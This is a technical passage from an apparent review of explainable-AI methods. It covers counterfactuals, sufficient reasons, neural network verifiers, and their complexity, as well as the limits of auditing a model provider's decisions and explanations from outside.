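The theorem assumes that the bad group exists, and a stand-in that simplifies a model will usually have one. The theorem does not apply to an explanation that is meant to cover only certain inputs and is right about all of them. Li proposes building a set of explanations and combining them into one. But if the combined explanation still simplifies the model, it can have its own bad group, and the theorem then applies to it too.

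Li also trained five kinds of model on 10,000 simulated credit scores from a known linear formula. All five had low error, but their SHAP values differed enough to change the order of the features. Past delinquencies ranked slightly above credit utilisation for the support vector machine and slightly below it for the multi-layer perceptron. Li treats this as a failure of explanation because he measures faithfulness against the true relationships in the data. The result is much weaker evidence about faithfulness to a model, since different models can have different correct explanations.

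### How far the theorems reach

Bilodeau and colleagues and Günther and colleagues prove results about classes of functions. They show that a reader who knows only the class cannot safely draw some conclusions, because those conclusions are wrong for some functions in the class. A bank's actual network is one function, and its explanation may happen to be an excellent guide, but the reader cannot tell this from the explanation.

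She may also know more about the model than the theorems assume. "A network of this design, trained by this procedure on these loans" describes a much narrower class than "a piecewise linear function", and nobody has proved that attributions are uninformative over the narrower class. Bilodeau and colleagues say their theory does not rule out that such knowledge helps, and they ran their experiments partly for that reason. In those experiments, training did not seem to help SHAP or Integrated Gradients much, but it may well have helped gradients on the tabular data.

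The positive results also require much less than an understanding of the model. A Lipschitz constant or a limit on curvature is a single number, and nobody can work out from it what a network has learned to detect. Günther and colleagues cite research in which image classifiers with low curvature reached high accuracy. The low curvature would make such a classifier's gradients informative, but the classifier could still be as hard to understand as any other network. Conversely, a lender's rule with a sharp cut-off at an income of 50,000 is easy to read, but it has no Lipschitz constant, because one extra cent of income can turn a refusal into an approval.

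The developer still has to establish that the property holds, either by building the limit into the model or by proving it from the model's internal numbers. Running the model on many pairs of inputs can reveal that its output changes faster than the developer promised, but no finite number of runs can rule this out. Even a guaranteed limit may be too loose to be useful, as the step of size 1 showed for the gradient.

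## Explanations that can be proved or tested on the model

Counterfactuals and sufficient reasons are definite enough to check against the model. Running the model once on the changed input shows whether a counterfactual is true. A single run can also refute a sufficient reason, but confirming one takes a computation that covers every input with the stated values.

### Searching for a changed input

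In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed using counterfactuals to explain automated decisions without describing a model's internal logic. In their example, a lender refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them with £45,000. They wanted counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time.

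Their method searches for a changed input x′ that is close to the original x and whose output is close to a desired output y′:

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises distance from the original input. In practice the software finds the best x′ for a small λ, then raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues favour measuring distance as the sum of the absolute changes in the features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies in the data. This tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few features.

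Suppose a lender scores applicants by subtracting twice their debt from their income, both in thousands of pounds, and approves anyone who scores at least 10. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and a debt of £15,000 scores 0. She could reach 10 by earning £10,000 more or owing £5,000 less. If incomes typically vary by £8,000 and debts by £2,500, the distance is 10/8 = 1.25 for the income change and 5/2.5 = 2 for the debt change, so the search picks the higher income. With λ = 0.1 it stops at £39,375, slightly short of the £40,000 she needs, and raising λ narrows the gap.

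If debts typically varied by £5,000 instead, the second distance would be 1 and the search would pick the lower debt. Both counterfactuals are true for the same applicant under the same lender's rule, and the choice of distance only determines which one she hears about.

### What a true counterfactual leaves out

The lender in the earlier example requires a high income and either low debt or a long job history. It refuses five of the eight possible profiles, so each applicant it approves has five true counterfactuals. A model with thirty yes-or-no features that refuses half of all profiles has more than 500 million for each approval. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, chosen with attention to what the person can change, because the smallest change is not always the most helpful. But someone has to choose them, and even if nobody manipulates the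 search, a lender could tell every refused applicant about income and never mention another feature that matters just as much.

A counterfactual also leaves open how the model treats inputs between and beyond the two being compared. "You would have got the loan on £45,000" would be true even if the model approved only incomes between £44,000 and £46,000. Most readers will take it to mean "£45,000 or more", which assumes that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal. If the lender has built the model so that this cannot happen, the inference is safe, and the applicant needs to know only that one property of the model. Otherwise someone would have to run the model on many other incomes, much as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend for small changes.

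The changed input may also be unlike anything in the data. Laugel and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example without the model's label changing along the way. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated region of the input space where no such example supports the label. They showed that post-hoc searches risk returning unjustified counterfactuals. They also argued that no existing post-hoc method was satisfactorily faithful to both the classifier and the data, and that methods still needed to use the training examples.

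An unjustified counterfactual is still true of the model. An applicant who moved into the pocket would get her loan, at least until the bank retrained the model. But the pocket is probably an accident of training, so she learns little from it about why the model approves anyone else.

### Checking written claims against the model

Many people prefer explanations in ordinary sentences. In some recent systems, a language model chooses tools such as SHAP, runs them on another model and writes up the results. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) found that these write-ups were fluent but poor guides to what the other model would do. Their system, FAX, tests a draft explanation before the user sees it.

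FAX splits the draft into separate claims and looks at the evidence for each. If a claim rests only on SHAP or on the language model's general knowledge, FAX plans up to three tests of it. The tests may use only tools that Kim and colleagues call "inherently faithful", meaning that running the model determines whether the tool's main result is true. One of these tools edits the input and reports what the model does. Another searches for counterfactuals and accepts only edits that change the model's decision. FAX keeps claims that pass and removes or rewrites those that fail. When a test is inconclusive, it drops the claim or labels it uncertain.

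Kim and colleagues tried FAX on three agents trained to play Crafter, an open-world survival game. One seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. A draft explanation might be that an agent made a stone pickaxe to gather iron. FAX can remove the iron from the scene and run the agent again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, the claim fails.

To score an explanation, the researchers had a language model use it to make five predictions about what the agent would do in edited scenes, then ran the agent to check them. Over 41 scenarios, 46% of the predictions from FAX's explanations were right, compared with 17% for the same system without the tests and 20% for the best rival. When the language model reflected on its draft without testing it, the figure was 18%, so revision alone does not explain the gain. Some of the gain may come from the extra runs of the agent,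 since the researchers did not give any rival the same number of runs without aiming them at particular claims. The tests also increased the number of tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) used per question from about 15,000 to 39,000.

If the agent stops making pickaxes once the iron is gone, this shows the iron affected its decision in that scene. "It wanted iron" is a stronger claim because it is about the agent's aims, and other aims could produce the same result. Kim and colleagues warn against reading "verified" as a guarantee of global correctness. More than half of the predictions drawn from FAX's explanations were still wrong.

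### Proving a sufficient reason

No finite set of examples can establish a sufficient reason if the other features vary continuously. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, state the definition formally. A set of features S is a sufficient reason for the model's output on x if

f(x_S ; z_S̄) = f(x) for every input z,

where (x_S ; z_S̄) is the input that takes the features in S from x and all the others from z. Logicians also call this an abductive explanation. The set of all features trivially qualifies, so researchers look for a minimal reason, which has no feature to spare.

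A simple greedy algorithm finds one. It starts with all the features and tries to drop each in turn, and a feature stays out if the rest are still sufficient. For the applicant with a high income, low debt and a short job history, it goes like this:

1. Try dropping income. The lender refuses someone with a low income, low debt and a short job history, so income stays.
2. Try dropping debt. The lender refuses someone with a high income, high debt and a short job history, so debt stays.
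3. Try dropping job history. The lender approves everyone with a high income and low debt, so job history goes.

The result is high income and low debt, her only minimal reason. An applicant who also has a long job history has two minimal reasons. If the algorithm tries dropping debt before job history, it returns income and job history. In the opposite order, it returns income and debt. The algorithm cannot save time by dropping at once every feature that is harmless to drop alone, because dropping both debt and job history would leave only income, which is not sufficient.

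The order can also affect the size of the result. Suppose another lender approves anyone who either owns a house or has both a high income and low debt. For an applicant with all three, the algorithm returns income and debt if it drops the house first. That result is minimal, since neither feature can be dropped, but it isn't the smallest, because the house alone would have been enough.

### Solvers and verifiers

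The difficult step is checking whether a set is sufficient. Since there are usually too many inputs to try, researchers search for an exception. They write the model as a list of logical or arithmetic constraints, add the fixed values, and use a solver to look for an input that meets the constraints but gets a different output. Any such input is a counterfactual, and it refutes the proposed reason. If the solver shows that no such input exists, that proves the reason is sufficient.

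For neural networks, programs called verifiers do this. They mostly handle networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into 0. The verifier calculates a lower bound on the margin, which is how far the winning label's score is above the others. If the bound is positive, no input in the range can change the label. Otherwise, the verifier splits the problem into two cases, one where a particular ReLU's input is positive and one where it is negative, and calculates a bound for each.

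A network might have the margin ½ + ReLU(x) − x, where x can be anything from −1 to 1. Bounding each term separately gives a lower bound of ½ + 0 − 1 = −½, which doesn't show whether the margin can become negative. But if x is positive or zero, ReLU(x) equals x and the margin is exactly ½. If x is negative, ReLU(x) is 0 and the margin is more than ½. The margin is positive in both cases, so the verifier has proved that x cannot change the label.

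Such a proof requires the complete model, including its internal numbers, but nobody has to know what any unit in the network responds to. An explanation of one decision can therefore be proved true of a model that nobody understands. The proof may run to thousands of cases, so people are unlikely to learn much about the network from it. They only have to understand the conclusion, such as "these features determine the label".

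### How large a network can be

The largest network explained in this literature so far appears to have about 230,000 ReLUs and 17.2 million parameters. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) explained it with an algorithm called FaVeX in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*. The network is far smaller than a modern language model. It was also an easier case than most networks of its size, because its developers had trained it to resist small changes to its input in a way that verifiers can prove.

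The explanations are also weaker than the definition above, which lets the other features take any value at all. De Palma and colleagues let each remaining pixel move only by a small amount from its value in the original image. These are their average results for sufficient reasons on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 1,024 pixels each:

| ReLUs in the network | Parameters | Allowed change per pixel | Pixels in the reason | Time per image |
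|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 157,000 | 2/255 of the range | 204 | 14 seconds |
| 24,600 | 218,000 | 8/255 | 461 | 2.5 hours |
| 230,000 | 17.2 million | 16/255 | 731 | 7.1 hours |

The rows don't isolate the effect of network size, because the allowed change grows too, and the last row averages only three images. But a reason that contains 731 of 1,024 pixels hardly explains anything. The verifier found no counterexample for any of the 731, and each stayed in the set because the verifier ran out of time before showing it was safe to drop. The set is certainly sufficient, but it may include hundreds of pixels that make no difference.

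De Palma and colleagues propose a more informative explanation that sorts the pixels into three groups. The verifier has proved that the pixels in the first group can vary together without changing the label. For each pixel in the second group, it has found a case where varying that pixel along with others changes the label. The third group contains the pixels it could not decide in the time allowed. Unlike the standard algorithm, theirs lets these undecided pixels keep varying in later checks, which makes label changes easier to find. For the largest network, it took 1.8 hours per image and put 467 pixels in the second group and 266 in the third.

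Faster methods give up some exactness. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) calculate a worst-case contribution for each feature, using bounds that are loose but quick to compute. They then drop a whole batch of features if the batch's combined worst case can't change the label. On a road-sign classifier, this gave reasons of about 322 pixels in 7 seconds, while an earlier method took 185 seconds to reach 338. They also produced what they describe as the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a common type of deep image classifier. These reasons are sufficient because the bounds can overstate a feature's effect but not understate it. However, they are minimal only relative to those bounds, so an exact verifier might drop more pixels.

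*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) points out that even a short list of pixels is hard to interpret. Some researchers therefore express the reasons for a prediction in concepts such as "wheel" or "fur". *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) guarantees that the concepts it highlights are minimal and sufficient for the prediction. But the guarantee applies at a linear layer with bounded inputs inside the network, and one unit in that layer may respond to several unrelated things. The proof covers only the units, so showing that a particular unit stands for "wheel" requires separate evidence.

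### The smallest reason for one decision and for all of them

Bassan, Amir and Katz compared the difficulty of finding sufficient reasons for one decision and for the whole model. They call a set of features a global sufficient reason if it is a sufficient reason for every input. In other words, once someone knows the values of those features, the output is settled, whatever the values are. For the lender, the only such set is all three features. The table shows how hard it is to find the smallest reason of each kind:

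| Model | Smallest reason for one decision | Smallest global reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

A polynomial-time method is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows such a method for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems, and most researchers believe none exists. They believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, and that no polynomial-time method could solve them even with instant answers to every NP-complete problem.

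A points system shows why individual decisions are easier to explain in linear models. Suppose a lender gives 5 points for a high income, 3 for low debt, 2 for a long job history and 1 for savings, and approves anyone with at least 7. To explain the approval of an applicant with all four, one can add the features in order, starting with the one worth the most points, and stop when the total reaches 7. High income and low debt total 8, so they are enough for approval regardless of job history and savings.

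Finding the global reason requires checking whether savings can ever change a decision. They can only if some combination of the other features gives exactly 6 points. No combination of 5, 3 and 2 does, so savings never affect the decision. If the lender raised the threshold to 8, savings would matter to everyone with a high income, high debt and a long job history, who would have 7 points without savings. With many features, finding a combination with a given total is the subset-sum problem, a standard hard problem that Bassan and colleagues used in their proof.

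Individual decisions by trees and networks are harder to explain because each can have an enormous number of minimal reasons. If a model approves when at least 11 of 21 features are favourable, and all 21 are, then any 11 of them form a minimal reason. That makes 352,716 minimal reasons, and the number can grow almost as fast as 2ⁿ for n features. The reasons in this example are all the same size, but in other models the sizes differ, and the greedy algorithm may return a long one. For a network, searching through all these sets is harder still because each one is hard to check.

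A model has only one minimal global sufficient reason. Suppose S and T are both global sufficient reasons, and two inputs x and z agree on the features that S and T share. A third input takes the features in S from x and all the others from z. It agrees with x on S and with z on T, so it has the same output as both. Therefore x and z have the same output, and the shared features alone are sufficient. This argument fails for a single decision because T would then be a reason only for x, and it would guarantee nothing about a third input that differs from x on T's features.

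Since there is only one minimal global reason, the greedy algorithm finds it whatever order it checks the features in, and this reason is also the smallest. For a tree, each check takes polynomial time because the algorithm can compare every pair of leaves with different outputs. For a network, the algorithm needs one verifier call per feature, though each call may be slow.

So it can be easier to find out which features a network ever uses than to find the smallest reason for one of its decisions. This does not make the whole network easier to understand, because a global sufficient reason is only a list of features. It may include nearly all of them, and it does not show how the network combines them. The hardness results for single decisions also concern finding the smallest reason. It is less demanding to find a reason that is true but not necessarily the smallest, such as the path to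 a leaf of a decision tree.

### How counterfactuals and sufficient reasons fit together

A contrastive reason is a set of features that one could change to alter the output, so every counterfactual supplies one. For the applicant with a high income, low debt and a long job history, changing income alone is enough, and so is changing both debt and job history. A sufficient reason must include at least one feature from each of these sets, because otherwise one could alter the output without changing any feature in the reason. The smallest sets that meet this requirement are income with debt and income with job history, which are her two minimal sufficient reasons. In mathematics, a set that overlaps every set in a collection is called a hitting set.

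Bassan and colleagues proved that the same relationship connects single decisions to the whole model. The smallest global sufficient reason is the smallest hitting set for the contrastive reasons of all inputs together. For the lender, changing income alone reverses the result for some applicants, changing debt alone reverses it for others, and changing job history alone reverses it for others still, so the global reason must include all three features. In general, it contains exactly the features that can each change the output alone for at least one input. No other features are needed, because if changing several features together alters the output, changing them one at a time must also alter it at some step, and only one feature changes at that step.

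Someone who knew all the counterfactuals for every decision would therefore know which features the model uses. A few counterfactuals can show that some features matter, but not that the others never do.

### When features interact

A neural additive model is a network that processes each feature separately and adds up the results, so each feature contributes independently, as in the points system. Finding the smallest sufficient reason for one of its decisions takes a number of verifier calls proportional to the number of features. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) proved that this problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as it is for networks in general, if some parts of the network can combine a few features, even with a fixed limit on how many each part combines.

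They found two ways around this. One is to build the network so that the groups of interacting features overlap very little. The other is to require a stronger kind of sufficiency, in which the output must stay the same even if each part of the network receives a different value for the same missing feature. No real input could do this, but allowing for it lets the verifier bound each part separately. Any set of features that passes is also sufficient in the ordinary sense, although it may be larger than necessary. In experiments on nine benchmarks, the explanations were much smaller than those from standard greedy algorithms, and the networks were more accurate than purely additive ones.

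### Reasons that hold most of the time

Allowing exceptions can also shorten reasons. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) studies reasons that preserve the output with at least a chosen probability when the other features vary as they do in a population. If all eight of the lender's profiles are equally common, 75% of applicants with high income are approved. For the applicant with low debt and a short job history, income is therefore a sufficient reason at a threshold of 70%.

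But adding a feature can now make a reason worse. A high income and a short job history give only a 50% chance of approval. This breaks the greedy algorithm, which relies on a set staying sufficient when features are added. If the algorithm tries to remove income, debt and job history in that order, one pass returns income and debt and misses the shorter reason, income alone. Finding even a minimal reason of this kind is NP-hard for a decision tree, whereas finding a minimal exact reason takes polynomial time.

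The global version averages the probability over all applicants, and adding a feature never lowers this average. With no features known, two random applicants get the same result 53% of the time. This rises to 81% if they have the same income, and to 88% if they also have the same debt. Bassan, Huang and Katz used this property to prove that a minimal global reason can be found in polynomial time for decision trees, and for any model, including a neural network, if the population is a fixed dataset. For a fixed dataset, they can also guarantee a reason whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest. Under standard assumptions, no comparable guarantee is possible for single decisions.

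*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* argues that a reason that works on a fixed dataset may miss interactions that show up elsewhere. It gives an algorithm that covers the whole space of possible inputs and needs only to run the model. With high probability, the algorithm returns a set of at most k features whose average is within a chosen margin of the best possible for that size. The computation required rises steeply with k, but a small k may be enough because people can handle only four or five interacting variables, according to psychological research the paper cites.

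These global results do not show how reliable the reason is for a particular applicant. Income predicts the lender's decision perfectly for everyone with a low income, but for someone with a high income, high debt and a short job history, it predicts the wrong decision three times out of four.

### Which inputs the guarantee covers

An exact sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of the other features, including combinations that never occur. Suppose the lender's model refuses high-income applicants only when they have both high debt and a short job history, and no real applicant has this combination. "High income" would then be a good reason in practice, because the lender approves every high-income applicant it sees. The formal definition still requires a second feature, because the model would refuse an applicant with that combination. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*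 has the same problem, since it assumes that the features vary independently.

The network verifiers limit how much each pixel may change, which excludes most absurd images but also nearly all real ones. Another photograph of the same car differs from the first by far more than 16/255 in many pixels. The proof therefore shows that the label is stable around one photograph, but doesn't cover other cars. Neither range of inputs matches the one people usually care about, the inputs the model will receive in use.

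With text, a sufficient reason may not exist if it has to be a piece of the input that guarantees the label wherever it appears. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, give the example of a positive review that consists of the word "great". Even the complete review doesn't guarantee a positive label, because "not great" contains it and is negative. This problem cannot arise when all inputs have the same fixed set of features, as in a loan application, because one complete input is then never part of another.

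Weinbauer and colleagues looked for such cases in ten datasets of text, proteins and molecules, and found them in nine. No classifier that fits the labels in those nine can have a sufficient reason of this kind for every input. In one set of enzymes, only 2.2% of the examples were contained in an example with a different label, but removing all the conflicts would have required relabelling 82% of the data. An explanation could avoid the problem by also fixing the length of the text, but it would then cover only texts of that length. Many existing tests require only that the label stay the same when everything outside the explanation is deleted. Some explanation always meets this weaker requirement, but Weinbauer and colleagues identified tasks where the explanations that meet it give no information about the classifier.

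## What outsiders can verify from decisions and explanations alone

A refused applicant has only her own file, the decision, and whatever explanation came with it. She cannot run the lender's network on an altered version of her file or give the network to a verifier. Even if the explanation is perfectly faithful, she may be unable to tell it from one the lender invented.

### The bouncer problem

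Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare her position with that of someone turned away from a club. A bouncer who rejects people for the colour of their skin will not admit it, because such discrimination is illegal. He will give a reason the person is likely to accept, such as her shoes.

Le Merrer and Trédan divide a model's features into permitted ones and forbidden ones, where "forbidden" covers anything the provider does not want to mention. They call a model legitimate if changing the forbidden features never changes its decision. A dishonest provider can then proceed like this:

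1. Decide the case with the real model, which uses forbidden features.
2. Find a legitimate model that gives the same decision in this one case.
3. Send the real decision with a faithful explanation of the legitimate model.

Suppose a lender secretly uses age. It approves applicants under 60 who have either a high income or low debt, but requires both from applicants aged 60 or over. It refuses a 65-year-old with a high income and high debt. Le Merrer and Trédan give an algorithm for decision trees that deletes every test on a forbidden attribute, in this case age, and keeps the branch the applicant took. This leaves the rule "approve if income is high and debt is low", so the lender tells her that her debt is too high.

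The stated reason is true as a counterfactual, even of the real model, since the lender would have approved her if her debt had been low. But it is not a sufficient reason for the denial, because the lender approves 40-year-olds with the same income and debt. She can check the reason against her file and the decision, and it fits both.

A single explanation can never reveal that a lender based a refusal on a forbidden feature. For any refusal, there is a legitimate rule that refuses everyone with exactly this applicant's permitted features and approves everyone else. An honest lender using that rule could send the same decision and explanation, so an outsider cannot tell the two lenders apart from the letter. An explanation based on such a narrow rule would look odd, but the dishonest lender has many others to choose from, because half of all legitimate rules would also have refused this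 applicant.

### Looking for an incoherent pair

The 65-year-old and a 40-year-old with the same income and debt form what Le Merrer and Trédan call an incoherent pair, meaning two inputs with the same permitted features but different decisions. Such a pair proves that the model uses a forbidden feature. Every model that uses a forbidden feature has at least one such pair, because if people with the same permitted features always got the same decision, the decision would depend on those features alone.

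Enough queries will therefore always expose the lender, but testers may have to try every possible input, and a search that finds nothing does not clear the lender. The testers also have to know all the permitted features. If the lender uses a permitted feature they don't know about, two applicants who look identical to them may legitimately get different answers. Le Merrer and Trédan cite a study of Facebook advertising that found up to 893 features.

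They measured how hard the search is on the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 bank customers by 24 features. They trained 30 small neural networks to predict credit risk, with an average accuracy of 77%, and treated four features as forbidden: employment, sex and marital status (a single feature), age, and being a foreigner. For each network, they took 50 customers and replaced each customer's forbidden features with those of each of the other 49 in turn. The decision changed in 4.25% of these swaps on average. When they swapped just sex and marital status, it changed in 0.27%.

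Le Merrer and Trédan put the number of pairs needed for 99% confidence at 160, but at their average rate of 4.25%, 107 are enough. The chance of missing every time in n independent tries is 0.9575ⁿ, which first drops below 1% at n = 107. The rate varied a lot between networks, with a standard deviation of 3.13 percentage points, and a network one standard deviation below the average would need about 409 pairs.

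A regulator could send 107 pairs of queries, but an applicant could not, and a provider could block anyone who sent that many. The test also didn't use the explanations, so it would work just as well on a lender that never gave any.

Honest explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) showed in *XAudit* that one query is enough for a linear classifier. The closest counterfactual lies straight across the decision boundary, so it differs from the original input in exactly the features with non-zero weight, and the auditor only has to check whether age is one of them.

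That result assumes a truthful provider. They concede that no auditor can detect a provider that answers every query from a different model. If the decisions are genuine and only the explanations are false, the auditor can check the explanations, but this can take many samples. By the bound they use, checking an anchor's stated precision to within 4.25 percentage points at 99% confidence takes up to 1,467 samples from inside the anchor, compared with 107 pairs to catch a model that treats 4.25% of pairs differently. They recommend that an auditor who expects lies test pairs and ignore the anchors.

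### Consistency and sufficiency

Applicants who compare their letters can check more than any one of them could alone. Dasgupta and colleagues defined two measures of what such a group could find. Consistency is the probability that two people who receive the same explanation also receive the same decision. Sufficiency is the probability that a person to whom an explanation applies gets the decision it was used to justify, even if the provider gave that person a different one.

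Suppose the lender that requires a high income and either low debt or a long job history gives each applicant a single feature as the reason for its decision. It cites "high income" for everyone it approves, "low income" for everyone with a low income, and "high debt" for the remaining applicants, who have a high income, high debt and a short job history.

| Reason | Profiles that receive it | Same decision among them | Profiles it applies to | Same decision among them |
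|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Low income | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| High debt | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Averaged over the eight profiles, consistency is 1 and sufficiency is 7/8.

Consistency is easy to satisfy, even for the lender that hides its use of age, because it only requires never giving the same reason for opposite decisions. SHAP is always consistent because its values add up to the output minus a constant, so two people with identical values must have identical outputs. Sufficiency is harder for the dishonest lender to satisfy, because "your debt is high" also applies to the 40-year-old it approved. But testing sufficiency requires knowing who else an explanation applies to, and a list of SHAP values does not specify that.

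To estimate either measure, Dasgupta and colleagues collect a sample of cases and, for each one, count how many of the other cases with the same explanation got the same decision. A case whose explanation matches no other counts as zero, so the sample has to grow in proportion to the number of different explanations. They tested this on decision trees that served as their own explanations, so the true score was 1. A very small sample gave an accurate estimate for a tree with 64 leaves, but they needed 4,300 cases to get an estimate of even 0.9 for a tree with 2,048 leaves.

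A faithful explainer can even score 0. One of their explainers for film reviews highlighted every word. Its true consistency and sufficiency are both 1, since identical reviews get identical labels, but the estimates were 0 because no two reviews in the sample were the same. On a census dataset called Adult, they estimated SHAP's consistency at 0.02. Coarsening the numbers in SHAP's explanations so that more people shared them raised the estimate to as much as 0.95, but that score applies to the coarsened explanations.

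They also proved that sometimes no estimator works. Two explainers can, with probability 1, give identical explanations on every finite sample, even though one has a consistency and sufficiency of 1 and the other of 0.5. A low estimate can therefore mean either that the explanations are unfaithful or only that nobody can test them.

### Regions too small to audit

Explanations of continuous data rarely repeat, so Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, looked at overlap between explanations instead. They treat an explanation as a region around the case plus a simple rule meant to imitate the model within that region. For an anchor, the region is a box and the rule is a constant answer. For gradients and LIME, the region is roughly a ball and the rule is linear. SHAP does not fit this format.

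An explanation's local loss is the share of cases in its region where the rule and the model disagree. The auditor chooses a tolerance γ, such as 10%, and tries to estimate what share of all explanations have a local loss of at least γ. Locality (λ) is the smallest share of the population that falls inside any explanation's region, so a small λ means at least one region covers very little of the population.

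The auditor gets a random sample of cases with their decisions and explanations, and cannot ask about any others. To test one applicant's explanation, she needs other applicants in the region that explanation covers. If each region holds one applicant in a thousand, a sample of 1,000 will contain about one other person per region, too few to estimate an error rate.

She might hope to pool weak evidence from many regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg rule this out in general by constructing models for which a handful of cases from a region carry no information at all about which model she is facing. For any auditor, they prove, there is a model with a set of anchors on which her estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if the sample is no larger than

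n = c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε)),

where c₀ and c₁ are constants and ε is the larger of the two margins of error she allows, one on the tolerance (ε₁) and one on the final share (ε₂). They also give an auditing method that succeeds for every model with a sample of about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²),

ignoring logarithmic factors. It splits the sample in two and uses one half to test the explanations of the other. For small margins, both formulas grow roughly as 1/λ, so halving the smallest region about doubles the data an auditor needs.

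The size of the regions depends on the model and the kind of explanation. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the population lies on three concentric spheres, with a third on each. The model approves everyone on the inner and outer spheres and refuses everyone on the middle one. A gradient-style explanation of a case on the outer sphere has to consist of a ball around that case and a linear rule for the points inside it. A large ball contains curved pieces of several spheres, which no flat boundary can separate. A ball small enough for the spheres to look flat contains almost nobody. If the gaps between the spheres are suitably small, the explanation either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features.

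With five features, an accurate explanation covers at most one case in 81. With 20 features, the limit is 3⁻¹⁹, or about one case in 1.16 billion. If everyone on Earth applied for a loan, the explanation would cover at most about seven people.

This model is simple. It refuses cases at one distance from the centre and approves the rest, and that rule explains all its decisions. The difficulty comes entirely from explaining it with balls and linear rules. The example is artificial, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg believe real image explanations have the same problem, since a saliency map for one photograph would hardly predict the label of any other natural photograph. They think anchors on tables with few columns can be audited.

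Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Conditional Averages*, refined the result for explanations with a constant rule. Roughly, how large an audit must be depends on how many cases one can pick without any of them lying in another's region. That number is large when there are many small, separate regions, but it can stay small when regions overlap heavily.

### Giving the auditor the model

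Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that a collective of users can never guarantee that explanations are trustworthy, and that the only way forward is an auditor with more access to the model. Such an auditor can generate 1,000 inputs inside a region and run the model on all of them, rather than wait for applicants who fall there. This estimates the error rate for inputs generated that way to within about 5 percentage points at 99% confidence, however small the region is.

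However, local loss is defined over the real population, and the inputs she generates may look nothing like real applicants. Bressan and colleagues proved that estimating the average decision in each region can be impossible even for someone who knows the model completely but not the population, because the averages depend on both. This problem goes away if the model gives the same decision throughout each region, which a verifier can sometimes prove.

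Outsiders also need to have the model itself, or at least be certain which model is answering. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculated how few answers a provider has to falsify when it recognises an auditor's queries. In a fairness audit with 200 people from each of two groups, changing two answers hides a gap of one percentage point. They cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted what it found.

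Their remedy is to have the provider answer many more queries without knowing which ones count, so it must falsify far more answers to hide the same gap. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) instead has auditors compare the answers with what they already know to be likely. Both methods concern decisions. To protect explanations as well, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri suggest giving the model to a trusted third party who answers the auditor's queries. The third party must then be trustworthy, and *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) studies platforms that cheat by colluding with an auditor.

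### Making the regions larger

A provider could make its explanations easier to audit by making each one cover more people, with some loss of accuracy. Dasgupta and colleagues give an example from the Adult data, where a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. They explain its predictions with anchors, which are rules meant to pick out people who mostly get the same prediction. For one farm worker, an anchor with a low precision requirement applied to 7,438 people in the test data, and 95% of them got the same prediction as he did. An anchor with a stricter requirement applied to 1,690 people, and 98% of them got the same prediction. Both groups are large enough to audit.

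Linear explanations also tend to lose accuracy as the region they cover grows. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) found that they fitted better in smaller neighbourhoods on every dataset it tested except COMPAS, where the model showed little local structure at any scale. On data like the three spheres, no size of ball gives a linear rule both accuracy and wide coverage. But a region of a different shape can provide both, since the rule "everyone at this distance from the centre is approved" covers a third of the population without error. Finding the right shape for a neural network may mean working out much of how the network works, which local explanations were meant to make unnecessary.

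### Proving that the explanation came from the model

Cryptography can keep a model secret and still stop its provider from explaining a different one. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this for LIME explanations. A bank first publishes a commitment, a short string that binds it to one set of model weights without revealing them. It then gives each customer the decision, the LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof lets the customer verify that the bank computed the explanation correctly from the committed weights, and reveals nothing else about them.

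LIME has several steps where a bank could cheat, and the proof has to cover each one. The bank and the customer each contribute a random number to the choice of altered inputs, so neither can pick convenient ones. The proof then covers the model's output on every altered input. Finally, the system checks that the linear model's coefficients are close enough to the best possible fit, because repeating the fitting inside the proof would be slow.

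Yadav and colleagues tested networks with two layers of 16 units and forests of five or six decision trees. With 300 altered inputs per explanation, the bank needed at most about a minute and a half to produce a proof for a network, and the customer could check it in 0.12 seconds. A variant that first searches for the decision boundary and explains the model there took nearly five minutes.

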